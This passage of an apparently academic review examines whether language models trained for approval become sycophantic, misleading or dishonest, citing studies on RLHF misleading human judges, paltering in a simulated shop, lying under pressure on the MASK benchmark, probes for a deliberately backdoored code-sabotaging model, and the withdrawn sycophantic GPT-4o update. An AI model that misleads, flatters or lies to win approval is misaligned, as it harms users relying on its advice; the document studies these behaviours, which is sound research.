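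*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares preference data with the example responses that developers use for instruction tuning. The researchers found a direction in each model's internal activity associated with sycophancy, then measured how far the training examples pointed in that direction. Both kinds of data pointed further in that direction than the average training example, but the preference data scored higher than the instruction-tuning data for only one model, OLMo 3.

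This would explain why Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its raters' preferences had any effect. Approval may still play a part, because the people or models who write example responses may favour agreeable ones for the same reasons that raters do. But this explanation makes it harder to attribute sycophancy to one training method. A chatbot trained only to copy example answers might also have told the woman with the headache what she hoped to hear.

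### Sounding right and being right

A more direct test is to train a model for approval and see whether its answers become more accurate or only more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues did this with two small open models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a model of human judgement, based either on people's verdicts on similar arguments or on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. The other model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which imitated the simple checks people tend to run.

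The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers to judge outputs from before and after training. The judges had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program, and earned more when they were right. Correctness barely rose in any of the three set-ups, but approval did:

| Set-up | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs people accepted, before training | After training |
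|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judgements | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only the problems the model got wrong both times, so they compare one wrong output with another. One reader accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. One faulty program passed all four tests its judge wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the official ones.

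For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for correctness. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs grew much less than under training for approval. The models' arguments for their answers were generally unconvincing, presumably because training had rewarded only the choice of answer.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems with the question-answering half of the experiment. These problems weaken what looks like a clean demonstration that the two kinds of training shape outputs for different ends. The training program cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered from what remained, so the model could hardly learn to answer correctly. The reward model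 received none of the passage and so could not check answers against it.

Chandna and colleagues re-ran the general-preferences set-up with whole passages, a newer model that could process them, and step-by-step reasoning. Training for approval now raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, the opposite of the original result.

Their re-run did not cover the human study or the programming experiment, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to guessing but did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore cannot fully explain the original result. They accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the original experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary practice.

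The two results are compatible. Being right is a good way to win approval when the grader has the facts and the model can find them, but when neither has the facts, an answer can win approval only by looking right. In the original experiment neither had them, probably by mistake. But a rater who knows no pharmacology and has three minutes to judge an answer about two medicines is in much the same position as that experiment's reward model, even if the chatbot knows more.

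### Measuring indifference to truth

In *Machine Bullshit*, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues turn Frankfurt's idea of unconcern for truth into a number. Their Bullshit Index compares what a model claims with what it seems to believe:

BI = 1 − |*r*(*p*, *y*)|

Here *y* is 1 when the model claims a statement is true and 0 when it claims the statement is false. The belief *p* is the probability the model assigns to the statement in a multiple-choice question, and *r* is the correlation between belief and claim over many statements.

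Suppose a model gives half of a set of statements a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. If it affirms only the first half, *r* is 1 and the index is 0. If it also affirms half of the 0.1 statements, *r* falls to about 0.58 and the index rises to 0.42. If it affirms nine-tenths of the 0.1 statements, the index is about 0.77. A model that lied by affirming only the 0.1 statements would also score 0, because its claims would depend on its beliefs as closely as an honest model's do.

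In the main experiment, a user in a simulated shop asked for a product with a certain feature, and the researchers controlled what information the assistant had about the cheapest item. Before training for approval, Llama-3-8b claimed that the item had the feature in 11.8 per cent of cases where it had information that the feature was missing, and in 20.9 per cent of cases where it had no information. After training for immediate user satisfaction, these figures rose to 67.9 and 84.5 per cent, and the Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. The researchers compared the claims with the model's multiple-choice answers and concluded that it had become less committed to reporting what it knew, but not much more confused about the products.

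Ratings improved after training, with more than 80 per cent of replies getting the top score, but the buyers did less well. The most harmful behaviour was paltering, which means saying something true to mislead, as when an adviser mentions a fund's strong past returns and leaves out its risks. The harm it did to buyers nearly doubled after training.

The effect is large, but the conditions favoured it. The models were small and dated from 2023 and 2024, and the reward depended on satisfaction measured before any outcome could change it. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios for 100 kinds of assistant, the same training increased each of four forms of misleading talk, including paltering, by only 8 to 10 per cent. A language model labelled these forms and matched the majority view of human judges 70 to 90 per cent of the time, but the judges agreed with one another only slightly more than chance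 would predict.

The index also cannot show why a model's claims are only loosely connected to its beliefs. A shop assistant whose manager tells him to say yes to nearly everything would get a high score, even if he minded doing it. The index measures part of what Frankfurt meant, the loose connection between belief and speech, but not the speaker's attitude.

An instruction like the manager's also works on chatbots. When Liang and colleagues told models in the prompt that they served both a user and an institution with its own interests, unverified claims rose by about 26 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 27 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models' weights had not changed, so whoever deploys a chatbot can make its claims less dependent on evidence without further training. This fits accounts in which a chatbot's function depends partly on how it is deployed.

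### Rewarding checked answers

In the experiments for *Beyond Binary Rewards*, training for correctness with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward made the models' calibration worse. Adding the Brier score to the reward substantially improved calibration while accuracy stayed high. This also worked better than training a separate classifier afterwards to estimate how likely each answer was to be right.

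The improvement extended to kinds of question that were not in the training, so the model probably learned something general about when its own answers are wrong. A crude rule, such as giving 60 per cent confidence to any answer about chemistry, could have improved its score on familiar material but would be little use on a new subject. The reward explicitly encouraged the model to be accurate about its own errors.

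*TruthRL* (2025) uses a simpler scoring rule, giving 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Its training method samples several replies to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a group contains one "I don't know" and one wrong answer. If both counted equally as failures, neither would beat the average, and the pair would have no effect on the model. Under TruthRL's scoring, the average is −0.5, so training makes "I don't know" more likely and the wrong answer less likely.

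In the experiments, this reward steadily increased abstentions on one group of questions and reduced them on another. The model was learning to treat different questions differently, rather than simply becoming timid. The woman with the headache would want the same from a chatbot that knows about some pairs of medicines and not others.

Both studies used questions with known answers. It is less certain that the benefit carries over to advice, where there may be no answer to check. OpenAI trained o4-mini to reason, yet it got most of SimpleQA's questions wrong. One model's score can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but it does show that a model can be good at reasoning problems and still make many false claims about facts.

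When Wen and colleagues trained a model for correctness, its choices improved, but its arguments for them, which no grader had scored, did not become convincing. This suggests looking for problems in the parts of an output that are not graded. If a developer trained a chatbot against a table of drug interactions, its "yes" or "no" might become reliable while the explanation that followed still reflected earlier training. A reader would not see that the two had been trained differently.

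### What a model represents and what it says

In the poetry test and the simulated shop, researchers inferred what a model knew from its answers to other questions. Researchers can also look inside a model with a probe, a small program that learns to predict something, such as whether a statement is true, from the model's internal activity. Marks and Tegmark made models treat false statements as true by shifting their activity along certain directions, which suggests that patterns in this activity can affect the output. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, pushing a model's activity along one of the sycophancy directions made its replies more sycophantic, and the effect was stronger at some layers than at others.

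*Still no lie detector for language models*, a 2024 article by the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, refers in its subtitle to both empirical and conceptual roadblocks. Wen and colleagues ran into an empirical one. They took a probe that could spot faulty programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them when a certain trigger appeared. Given one faulty and one sound program from that model, the probe ranked them correctly 99.3 per cent of the time, but on the model trained for approval it did little better than chance.

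One explanation is that a model trained to sabotage its code on cue needs an internal signal to trigger the sabotage, and a probe can find that signal. A model that has learned to write programs that look right may have no such signal, because it may not represent the faulty ones as faulty. In that case there is no deception to detect, although the programmer gets bad code from both models.

Even when a probe works, it may be tracking something that merely correlates with truth, as Landau and Keren's caution implies. A probe trained on statements about capital cities, for instance, might be tracking what people often write. Testing it on the popular falsehood about the two medicines would show whether it tracks truth or popularity. As another check, a probe that tracks truth should reverse its classification when someone adds "not" to a sentence. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) examines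 whether truth directions stay consistent under such logical transformations and carry over to question answering.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) concerns two causes of detector failure, role-play and spurious correlations. Role-play is difficult to handle because a model that writes a villain's lines produces falsehoods without trying to deceive the person who asked for them. A detector that flagged every villain would be useless to a novelist, but one that ignored anything resembling a performance might miss a chatbot playing the part of a confident doctor.

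*The MASK Benchmark* (Lee, Yue and Hendrycks, 2025) separates honesty from accuracy without relying on a probe. The researchers ask a model neutrally what it believes, then put it in a situation that gives it a reason to say something else. They measure accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts, and honesty by comparing the later statement with the belief. Suppose a chatbot says, when asked neutrally, that the two medicines are dangerous together, but tells a customer that they are safe because it has been instructed to promote one of them. It is accurate but dishonest. A chatbot that believed the medicines were safe together and told the customer so would be honest but wrong.

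Larger models were more accurate on this test but no more honest about what they knew. Most of the leading models of early 2025 did well on existing tests of truthfulness, many of which measure accuracy, but showed a substantial tendency to lie under pressure. Training for approval produced the same gap between accuracy and honesty in the simulated shop, although there it appeared in a single model before and after training.

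Some of the cases are less clearly lies than others. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which uses the benchmark, describes more than 1,500 examples in six groups. In one group, the model has private information and instructions that encourage it to tell the user something false, which is very like lying to a customer. In others, someone asks it to continue a draft that contains falsehoods or to write disinformation, and that person may know the text is false. A model that complies may harm third parties, but it is behaving more like an unscrupulous ghostwriter than a liar. A low score can therefore reflect obedience as much as a disregard for truth.

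Lee and colleagues also report that fairly simple adjustments to a model's internal activity made it more honest. These adjustments don't add any facts about the world, so when one changes a model's answer from false to true, the model must already have had the information. If the chatbot already had the correct information about the two medicines when it gave its false reassurance, teaching it more pharmacology would not have helped the woman.

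## Experiments that give a system something to lose

If a chatbot has the right information and still gives the wrong answer, giving it something to lose might make it use that information. A few researchers have built systems whose choices change how well the systems work afterwards. Many more have told a language model that it will earn money or lose points, when nothing happens to it either way. Real and stated stakes could have quite different effects, so results for one are weak evidence about the other.

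### A network that depends on what it recognizes

Homeostasis is the regulation that keeps a body's internal state within limits it can survive. In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tried to give a small neural network something similar. The network classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images. Digits from 0 to 4 lower the network's learning rate, and digits from 5 to 9 raise it. The learning rate sets how far each training example shifts the network's weights. The researchers compare the task to telling coffee from beer when you need one of them to regulate your alertness.

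It works like this:

1. The network looks at an image and predicts which digit it shows.
2. At intervals, for example every 100 images, it can also "ingest" the digit. If it thinks the digit is a 7, it considers raising its learning rate by a fixed step. If it thinks the digit is a 2, it considers lowering the rate.
3. It simulates two copies of itself, one with the changed rate and one with the current rate. Each copy trains on the most recent images and their labels, then classifies those images again.
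4. If the copy with the changed rate gets more of them right, the network adopts that rate. Otherwise it rejects the digit and keeps the old rate.
5. It learns from the current image at the rate it has chosen.

In the example settings, the rate starts at 0.005 and each step is 0.0005, so the network has to ingest at least ten digits, over about 1,000 images, to double its rate.

Man and colleagues compared this network with one whose learning rate stayed constant and one whose rate wandered at random. They also swapped labels during training. A swap might relabel every zero as "nine" and every nine as "zero", which also reverses the effects the two images have on the network. The number of swaps ranged from none to 500 per pass through the training images, and they ran each version 20 times. They repeated the experiment with Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images.

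When the labels never changed, the constant learning rate gave the best accuracy. The self-regulating network was only slightly worse with up to about 10 label swaps per pass. At 500 swaps, or one every 100 images, the network with the constant rate did little better than chance, while the self-regulating network kept improving. The self-regulating network also had the best average accuracy when calm and stormy periods alternated. But it raised its learning rate in stormy periods and hardly lowered it afterwards, which may explain why it did relatively poorly in later calm periods.

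Man and colleagues credit these gains to the network having "skin in the game", since a mistake about a digit can lead to a mistake about the digit's effect. Their published pseudocode makes this doubtful. Coffee keeps people awake even if they think it is beer, but in the pseudocode the learning rate moves in the direction that fits the network's *prediction*, whatever the image shows. If the network mistakes a 7 for a 2, it tries a lower rate, and the 7 never raises it.

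A wrong prediction has very little effect on this network, because it only changes which learning rate the network tries next. The useful part is probably step 3, which measures accuracy on labelled images directly. A network that tried a slightly higher or lower rate every 100 images, without ingesting digits, might adapt just as well. Man and colleagues did not test such a network, and they did not compare their design with ADAM, a standard method that adapts the size of each weight's adjustments during training. Their results show that adjusting the learning rate helps when labels keep changing, but they do not show that vulnerability helps. There seems to be no published replication.

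Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with the current labels. After a swap, the answer counted as correct for a picture of a zero is "nine". The network would adapt just as quickly if the person labelling the images were lying.

### Agents with needs

Other researchers build needs into reinforcement learning agents. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) uses an approach in which each internal variable has a set point, and the reward is how much closer the agent perceives itself getting to it. For example, if the set point for energy is 50, a meal that raises the agent's energy from 30 to 42 gives a reward of 12, because the distance from the set point falls from 20 to 8. The same meal eaten at 50 raises its energy to 62 and gives a reward of −12.

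The same work defines vulnerability as a loop in which an agent's poor condition makes it harder for the agent to look after itself, as when a hungry animal grows too weak to hunt. This is closer to a real stake than what the system faces in the digit experiment, where a poor choice of learning rate can be reversed a few hundred images later.

These designs are becoming more elaborate. The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent made up of several learners that each have their own need and compete to choose the next action. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes rewarding an agent according to the probability that it will stay in a good internal state. That probability could stand for the agent's chance of survival.

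These designs concern how an agent looks after itself, not what it tells anyone. Because the reward depends on the *perceived* state, an agent with a gauge stuck at 50 would also have no reason to eat as its energy fell. In one condition of *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, an agent can observe its partner's internal state as well as its own. A chatbot with the same ability could tell that the woman with the headache had become ill, but her illness would not affect its reward unless its designers also tied that reward to her condition.

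### Promises, pleas and tips

Anyone can type a stake into a prompt. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, added sentences such as "This is very important to my career" to the instructions for 45 tasks. They called the method EmotionPrompt and reported relative improvements of 8 per cent on one set of tasks and 115 per cent on another, a selection from a collection called BIG-Bench. The average scores of the six models they tested look much less impressive:

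| Tasks | Original prompt | Average over 11 added sentences | Best sentence for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction, no examples given | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
| Instruction Induction, five examples given | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 |
| BIG-Bench, no examples given | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |

Relative gains can be huge when a model starts near zero. Llama 2's BIG-Bench score rose 26-fold, but only from 0.06 to 1.56 on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is a human expert. The last column also makes the gains look larger, because choosing the best of 11 sentences after seeing the scores raises the average even if the scores differ only by chance.

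The career at risk was the user's, not the model's. Similarly, in a prompt from *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024), the user would go to prison and pay a fine if the model made mistakes. Zhao, Yang and colleagues tested three newer models in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026), using sentences that expressed six emotions, including fear and anger. Accuracy usually changed little, and medical exam questions were among the least affected. Saying "extremely afraid" instead of "afraid" made only a modest further difference. If the woman with the headache told the chatbot how frightened she was, it might reply more gently, but these results give little reason to expect a more accurate answer.

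Other prompts offer the model itself a reward. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested a claim from social media that chatbots answer better for a tip, by offering GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 between $1 and $1,000 for a perfect response. In a larger test, *Artificial Effort* (2026), the economists Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues examined whether chatbots could stand in for paid participants in experiments. They gave 23 models eight tasks, from adding numbers to solving small sudokus. Some prompts promised 50 cents for each correct answer, some ruled out any payment, and some also told the model that it was a human participant.

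The models got 68.6 per cent right with the promise of money and 68.1 per cent right without it. When the prompt said that they were human, they got 68.6 per cent right with or without the promise. Each condition had 3,680 answers, so an average effect of three or four percentage points would probably have shown up. The models also had room to improve, since they solved only a quarter of the sudokus in the control condition.

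Belotti and colleagues argue that a language model has no effort to hold back, because each query triggers a fixed computation. This is too simple for reasoning models, which can vary how much working they write before they answer. But the experiment left them little room to do so, because it limited each response to 2,048 tokens, including the working, and counted anything longer as wrong. A promise of money might have more effect on a model with no limit on its working, though nothing in these results suggests that it would.

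In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models predicted what other models would know. They were right 81.5 per cent of the time when they had to place fictional bets and 79.1 per cent of the time when they did not. With only 18 runs in total, a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

### Announced penalties

An announced penalty could change whether a model decides to answer, even though a promised reward can hardly give it knowledge it lacks. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave six models an extreme scoring rule, in which a wrong answer lost a point and a right answer or a refusal scored zero. The models should always have refused, but on graduate-level science questions they did so between 6 and 42 per cent of the time.

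When Wu and colleagues replaced the questions with a pure gamble that had the same payoffs, the models refused it 93 to 99 per cent of the time. They could evidently work out that the bet was bad, but mostly failed to when they also had to answer a science question. Splitting the job into separate prompts for answering, estimating confidence and deciding helped. With 1 point for a right answer and a loss of 8 for a wrong one, GPT-4o's score on medical exam questions rose from 0.16 to 0.48 out of a possible 1. Models can therefore fail to respond to a stated penalty because they have difficulty combining skills, not just because they are indifferent to the penalty.

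Newer models have a similar problem. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. At 100 points, answering improves the expected score only if the model is more than 99 per cent sure. Yet the models' stated confidence and rate of abstention hardly changed as the penalty rose. On a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-nano reported an average confidence of 51 per cent at penalties of 10 or more, but its decisions to answer or abstain matched the best policy for its stated confidence only 19 per cent of the time. When the researchers applied that policy for it, they eliminated nearly all its losses.

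Other studies, including the one by Kalai and colleagues, have found a stronger response. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that stated confidence predicted abstention in all four models it tested. This is compatible with the results above, because a model can decline the questions it is least sure of even if the announced penalty hardly affects how unsure it must be to decline.

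That cut-off can also be in an odd place. Moon cites a case in which GPT-4o abstained on 47 per cent of questions when the stated threshold was only 10 per cent confidence. In his own experiments, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent made models abstain slightly less when he left out the line offering "I abstain" as a reply. On up to 40 per cent of questions, a model's decisions were inconsistent with one another, for instance because it declined at a low threshold and answered at a higher one.

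### Penalties that change the weights

*Honesty over Accuracy* found that frontier models mostly ignored announced penalties. It also tested penalties imposed in training. The researchers trained a small model on logic puzzles, giving it 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong one. About 15 per cent of its answers were wrong when it was trained without a penalty, compared with fewer than 2 per cent when the penalty was 1, 2 or 5 points. With these penalties, the model also abstained much more on hard puzzles than on easy ones.

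With a penalty of 10, the model declined 97 per cent of the easy puzzles after 80 training steps. By step 300 it declined only 10 per cent of them, while still declining nearly all the hard ones. With a penalty of 20 it ended up declining everything. The effect was weaker on harder mathematics, where a penalty of 10 reduced another model's wrong answers from 11.4 to 2.75 per cent but made it decline about a third of the problems.

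In another test, the researchers picked a random penalty between 0 and 10 for each mathematics problem, stated it in the prompt and applied it in training. The model learned to make only limited use of the stated penalty, even though it was always accurate during training. Its abstention rate varied by 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points between models trained separately for each penalty.

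Whether the penalty used in training counts as a real stake depends on whether a change of weights can be a loss for the model. But the trained model keeps abstaining when nobody will penalize it, so it can be cautious without having anything to lose at the time. A developer could train the same caution into a chatbot that advises on medicines without first settling whether the chatbot has interests.

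### Responding to a stake or imitating someone who has one

A model's indifference to tips does not show that it has nothing to lose. Suppose a pharmacist found an anonymous note on her counter promising 50 cents for each correct answer. She would probably work as before, because she didn't believe the note or was already doing her best, and that wouldn't mean she had nothing at stake in her job. A tip or a threat in a prompt is only text, and the model may have no more reason to believe it than she has to believe the note.

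A positive result would be just as hard to interpret. Models learn from text by people who have jobs, debts and reputations, and who often write more carefully when a mistake could harm them. A model that became more careful after a threat might be continuing the text as such a person would. Imitation is unlikely to give a model new skills, but it could affect which parts of its knowledge the model reports.

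Giving a system something to gain or lose can also make its reports worse. *Read, Then Shade?* (2026) studies models that look at a picture and advise someone about what it shows, after a prompt tells them how the adviser will be paid. It concludes that a stated payoff can change what such a model reports. The evidence that models misreport the picture, rather than misread it, comes mainly from one small model. People also shade the truth when they stand to gain by it, so the models could again be imitating them, but the person who relies on the advice is misled either way.

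A better experiment would vary the warning and the loss separately. Researchers could give copies of a model a limited budget of tokens for a long task and warn some of them that each wrong answer would shrink it. They would then shrink the budget after wrong answers for half of the warned copies and half of the unwarned ones. If the warned copies changed their behavior as soon as they were warned, they would be responding to the words. If unwarned copies became more careful as their budget shrank, the loss itself would be affecting them. This would still not show that they minded the loss, since a program that manages a laptop's battery also uses less power as the charge runs down.

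## How deployed systems are used, selected and understood

Researchers choose the questions in an experiment and decide what counts as a good answer, but once a company releases a chatbot, users choose the questions and the company decides which version they get. According to Williams's account of deployment functions, what people use a system for helps determine what it is supposed to do. On that account, records of use are direct evidence about whether a chatbot is supposed to be accurate.

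### What people ask for

The largest published record comes from OpenAI. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. A language model sorted the messages by what the user seemed to want, and no person read them. "Asking" means seeking information or advice, such as who was president after Lincoln. "Doing" means having the chatbot produce something, such as a more formal version of an email. "Expressing" covers messages that do neither.

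| Messages | Asking | Doing | Expressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole period | 49% | 40% | 11% |
| Late June 2025 | 51.6% | 34.6% | 13.8% |
| Work-related messages only | 35% | 56% | 9% |

People sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and nearly three-quarters were unrelated to paid work. If the sample is representative, they asked it for information or advice more than 1.3 billion times a day.

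Chatterji and colleagues also sorted the messages by topic. By the summer of 2025, about 29 per cent were requests for practical guidance, about 24 per cent were requests for information, and about 24 per cent concerned writing. Requests for information seek facts that are the same for everyone, such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon, while practical guidance depends on the person, as a training plan does. The woman's question about her two medicines could fall under either, because the interaction is a general fact but the danger may depend on her kidneys. Only 4.2 per cent of messages concerned programming, and 1.9 per cent relationships and personal reflection.

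These figures cover accounts that individuals manage. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which continues the series, also leaves out organisations' accounts and Codex, the company's programming tool. OpenAI acknowledges that the data probably understate business and technical use.

OpenAI's August post *From asking to doing* (2026) says that people are moving from asking ChatGPT questions to having it do things. Its main figure is that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT to complete a task at work as outside work. This compares two settings, not two dates, so it doesn't establish a change over time. Outside work, asking is still the largest category. In the earlier data, the share of messages that asked ChatGPT to do something fell from nearly half to about a third within a year.

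Researchers outside the company have found no such shift either. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories, a total of 202,590 conversations between December 2022 and February 2026. Asking was the most common purpose throughout, and the share of conversations that delegated a task did not grow. Expressing rose to about a fifth of conversations in every country. Among 449 users whose first and last three active months were compared, the share of Expressing conversations rose by an average of 13.7 percentage points.

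The participants did paid piecework online and many were students, so they aren't representative of their countries. The study also counts whole conversations and defines Expressing a little differently from OpenAI, so it is unwise to compare its percentages directly with OpenAI's.

One of the researchers read 400 of the Expressing conversations in full. Nearly all contained a request for information, advice or help with a task as well as feelings. One user listed symptoms and then asked what a newly prescribed medicine does. If the woman with the headache had described her miserable week before asking about the painkiller, a classifier might have put her conversation under Expressing too, but a wrong answer would have been just as dangerous. The size of the category therefore doesn't reliably show how often accuracy matters.

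### Which functions the figures support

If use can give a system a function, ChatGPT has several: informing people's decisions, producing and altering text, and, in a smaller number of messages, keeping people company. These functions partly match what its designers intended. In its first account of the April 2025 update, OpenAI said its goal was for ChatGPT to help users "explore ideas, make decisions, or envision possibilities". A false answer about medicines fails a user who is making a decision, so it is a malfunction by both her standard and the designers'.

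Some tasks on that list are judged by a standard other than accuracy. About two-thirds of the writing messages in OpenAI's sample asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change text that the user supplied. If a leaflet contains the false claim that two medicines are safe together, a good translation will contain it too, because the user needs the translation to match the original.

The figures are harder to reconcile with the view that ChatGPT's main function is to sound human. A runner who asks for a qualifying time has no use for one that only sounds plausible. Hicks, Humphries and Slater, who hold that view, could answer that people use ChatGPT for something other than what OpenAI built it to do. But OpenAI publishes these figures to advertise how useful its product is, so it can hardly deny that ChatGPT is meant to be used this way.

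The shares also do not rank the functions by importance. A fire extinguisher that has only ever been used to prop open a door is still for putting out fires. In any case, health questions are not rare. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella grouped conversations by subject without using OpenAI's categories, health and wellness was the largest group in both India (8.0 per cent of conversations) and Brazil (9.2 per cent).

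To estimate whether people got what they wanted, Chatterji and colleagues had a model judge from each user's next message whether the user seemed satisfied. By July 2025, interactions judged good outnumbered those judged bad by more than four to one. Over the whole period, the ratio was above seven for self-expression, which includes greetings, role play and personal reflection, compared with 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for images and other media.

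People notice the fault immediately when they run a faulty program or look at a botched picture, but there is little to check in a chat about their day. This may explain the ranking, although the models may also have been worse at writing programs and making pictures.

Messages that asked for information or advice did better than the other two kinds, and OpenAI concludes that people value ChatGPT most as an advisor. That may well be true, but users usually send their next message, or give a thumbs-up, before the advice has had any consequences.

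### The update that pleased its testers

In April 2025, users' approval affected both how OpenAI trained a new version of GPT-4o and whether the company released it. OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made other changes, including some to make better use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, according to OpenAI, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

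The version then went through the usual review. Most of the standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test before release specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions and released the model.

The trial was poorly suited to catching this problem. Such trials measure thumbs-up ratings, which of two answers people prefer, and how people use the model. If training on thumbs-up ratings makes a model too agreeable, a trial that counts those ratings will make the fault look like an improvement.

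OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. Besides flattering people, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. That night OpenAI changed the instructions that accompany every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

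A selected-effect theorist would count this as selection among real variants. The new version was first favoured because it won approval, but within a week OpenAI had withdrawn it because of the company's view of how a model ought to treat people. OpenAI's two accounts mention distress and risky behaviour but give no figures for factual errors. The withdrawal is therefore good evidence that something besides approval can decide which model survives, but weaker evidence that accuracy does.

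The cause is also less certain than retellings of the episode tend to suggest. OpenAI believes the ratings contributed, but it does not describe a test that removed only the ratings. It also suspects that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to let problems such as hallucination block a launch, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Whether advice worked should affect a user's satisfaction after a month more than it affects a rating given seconds after reading. But long-term satisfaction also depends on habit and attachment. Some users protested when OpenAI later retired GPT-4o altogether. They may have found its answers more useful than its successor's, but people can also miss a familiar voice. A company that keeps a model available because users are attached to it is selecting for something other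 than accuracy.

### Errors in answers about the news

Users can be satisfied with wrong answers, so someone else has to check them. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC checked AI assistants' answers about the news. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* describes how journalists from the participating broadcasters rated more than 3,000 answers on whether they were accurate, credited their sources properly, kept opinion apart from fact and gave enough context. The answers came from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

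EBU (2025) reports that the journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Serious sourcing problems (missing, misleading or wrong attributions) appeared in 31 per cent, and major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information, appeared in 20 per cent. Including minor faults, ASIS International puts the share of answers with a problem at 81 per cent.

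The 45 per cent is the share of answers with a significant problem, not the share that were false. An answer could get every fact right and still count as faulty because it credited the facts to the wrong newspaper. At least 25 answers in every 100 had a significant problem but no major inaccuracy.

Gemini also accounts for much of the total, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers. In the full report by EBU and BBC, its rate for sourcing problems alone was 72 per cent, compared with less than 25 per cent for each of the other assistants. If the four assistants answered equal numbers of questions, the other three had significant problems in about 35 per cent of their answers on average.

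The assistants seemed to be improving. In a BBC study from February 2025, 51 per cent of answers to questions about BBC news had significant problems, compared with 37 per cent in the later study. The assistants' makers have released newer models since then, so these rates may be out of date.

The raters were journalists whose employers compete with AI assistants for an audience. These employers have a particular interest in sourcing, because an assistant that attributes a false claim to a broadcaster damages the broadcaster's reputation. That may have made the journalists strict, but a wrong attribution still misleads a reader who follows it.

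Wrong attributions also matter to the dispute about stakes. When an assistant credits a claim to the BBC, it points the reader to people who would be embarrassed if the claim were false and who may have to correct it. Their stake in the claim gives the reader a reason to trust the answer. If the BBC never made the claim, it has no such stake, and the reader is wrongly reassured. A correct attribution also lets the reader check the claim, as Landes recommends.

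The error rates apply only to news, so they do not show how often the same assistants were wrong about other subjects, such as medicines. They also cannot show whether the assistants are supposed to be accurate. EBU cites a Reuters Institute finding that 7 per cent of people who follow the news online, and 15 per cent of those under 25, used AI assistants for news in 2025.

### How far people trust the answers

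Two months after the EBU published those results, Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, asked 2,002 adults how much they trusted information from chatbots and from five other kinds of source. Each person answered for two of six topics, so about 670 people answered for each topic.

| Topic | Trust chatbots at least somewhat | Trust them very much |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | 70.8% | 23.5% |
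| Climate change | 69.8% | 24.4% |
| Legal matters | 69.0% | 18.7% |
| Health | 66.9% | 18.0% |
| Elections | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Personal relationships | 37.6% | 9.7% |

On every topic, people trusted chatbots less than experts and online search, but more than social media. They also trusted chatbots more than newspapers and television, although journalists had just found significant faults in nearly half of the chatbots' answers about the news. Nobody had rated newspapers and television by the same criteria, so the journalists' finding doesn't show that the public was wrong.

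Two-thirds of respondents trusted chatbots on health at least somewhat, but fewer than one in five trusted them very much. A person with moderate trust might act on an answer about a headache but ring a pharmacist about a heart drug. The survey measured attitudes and did not observe what people did with the answers.

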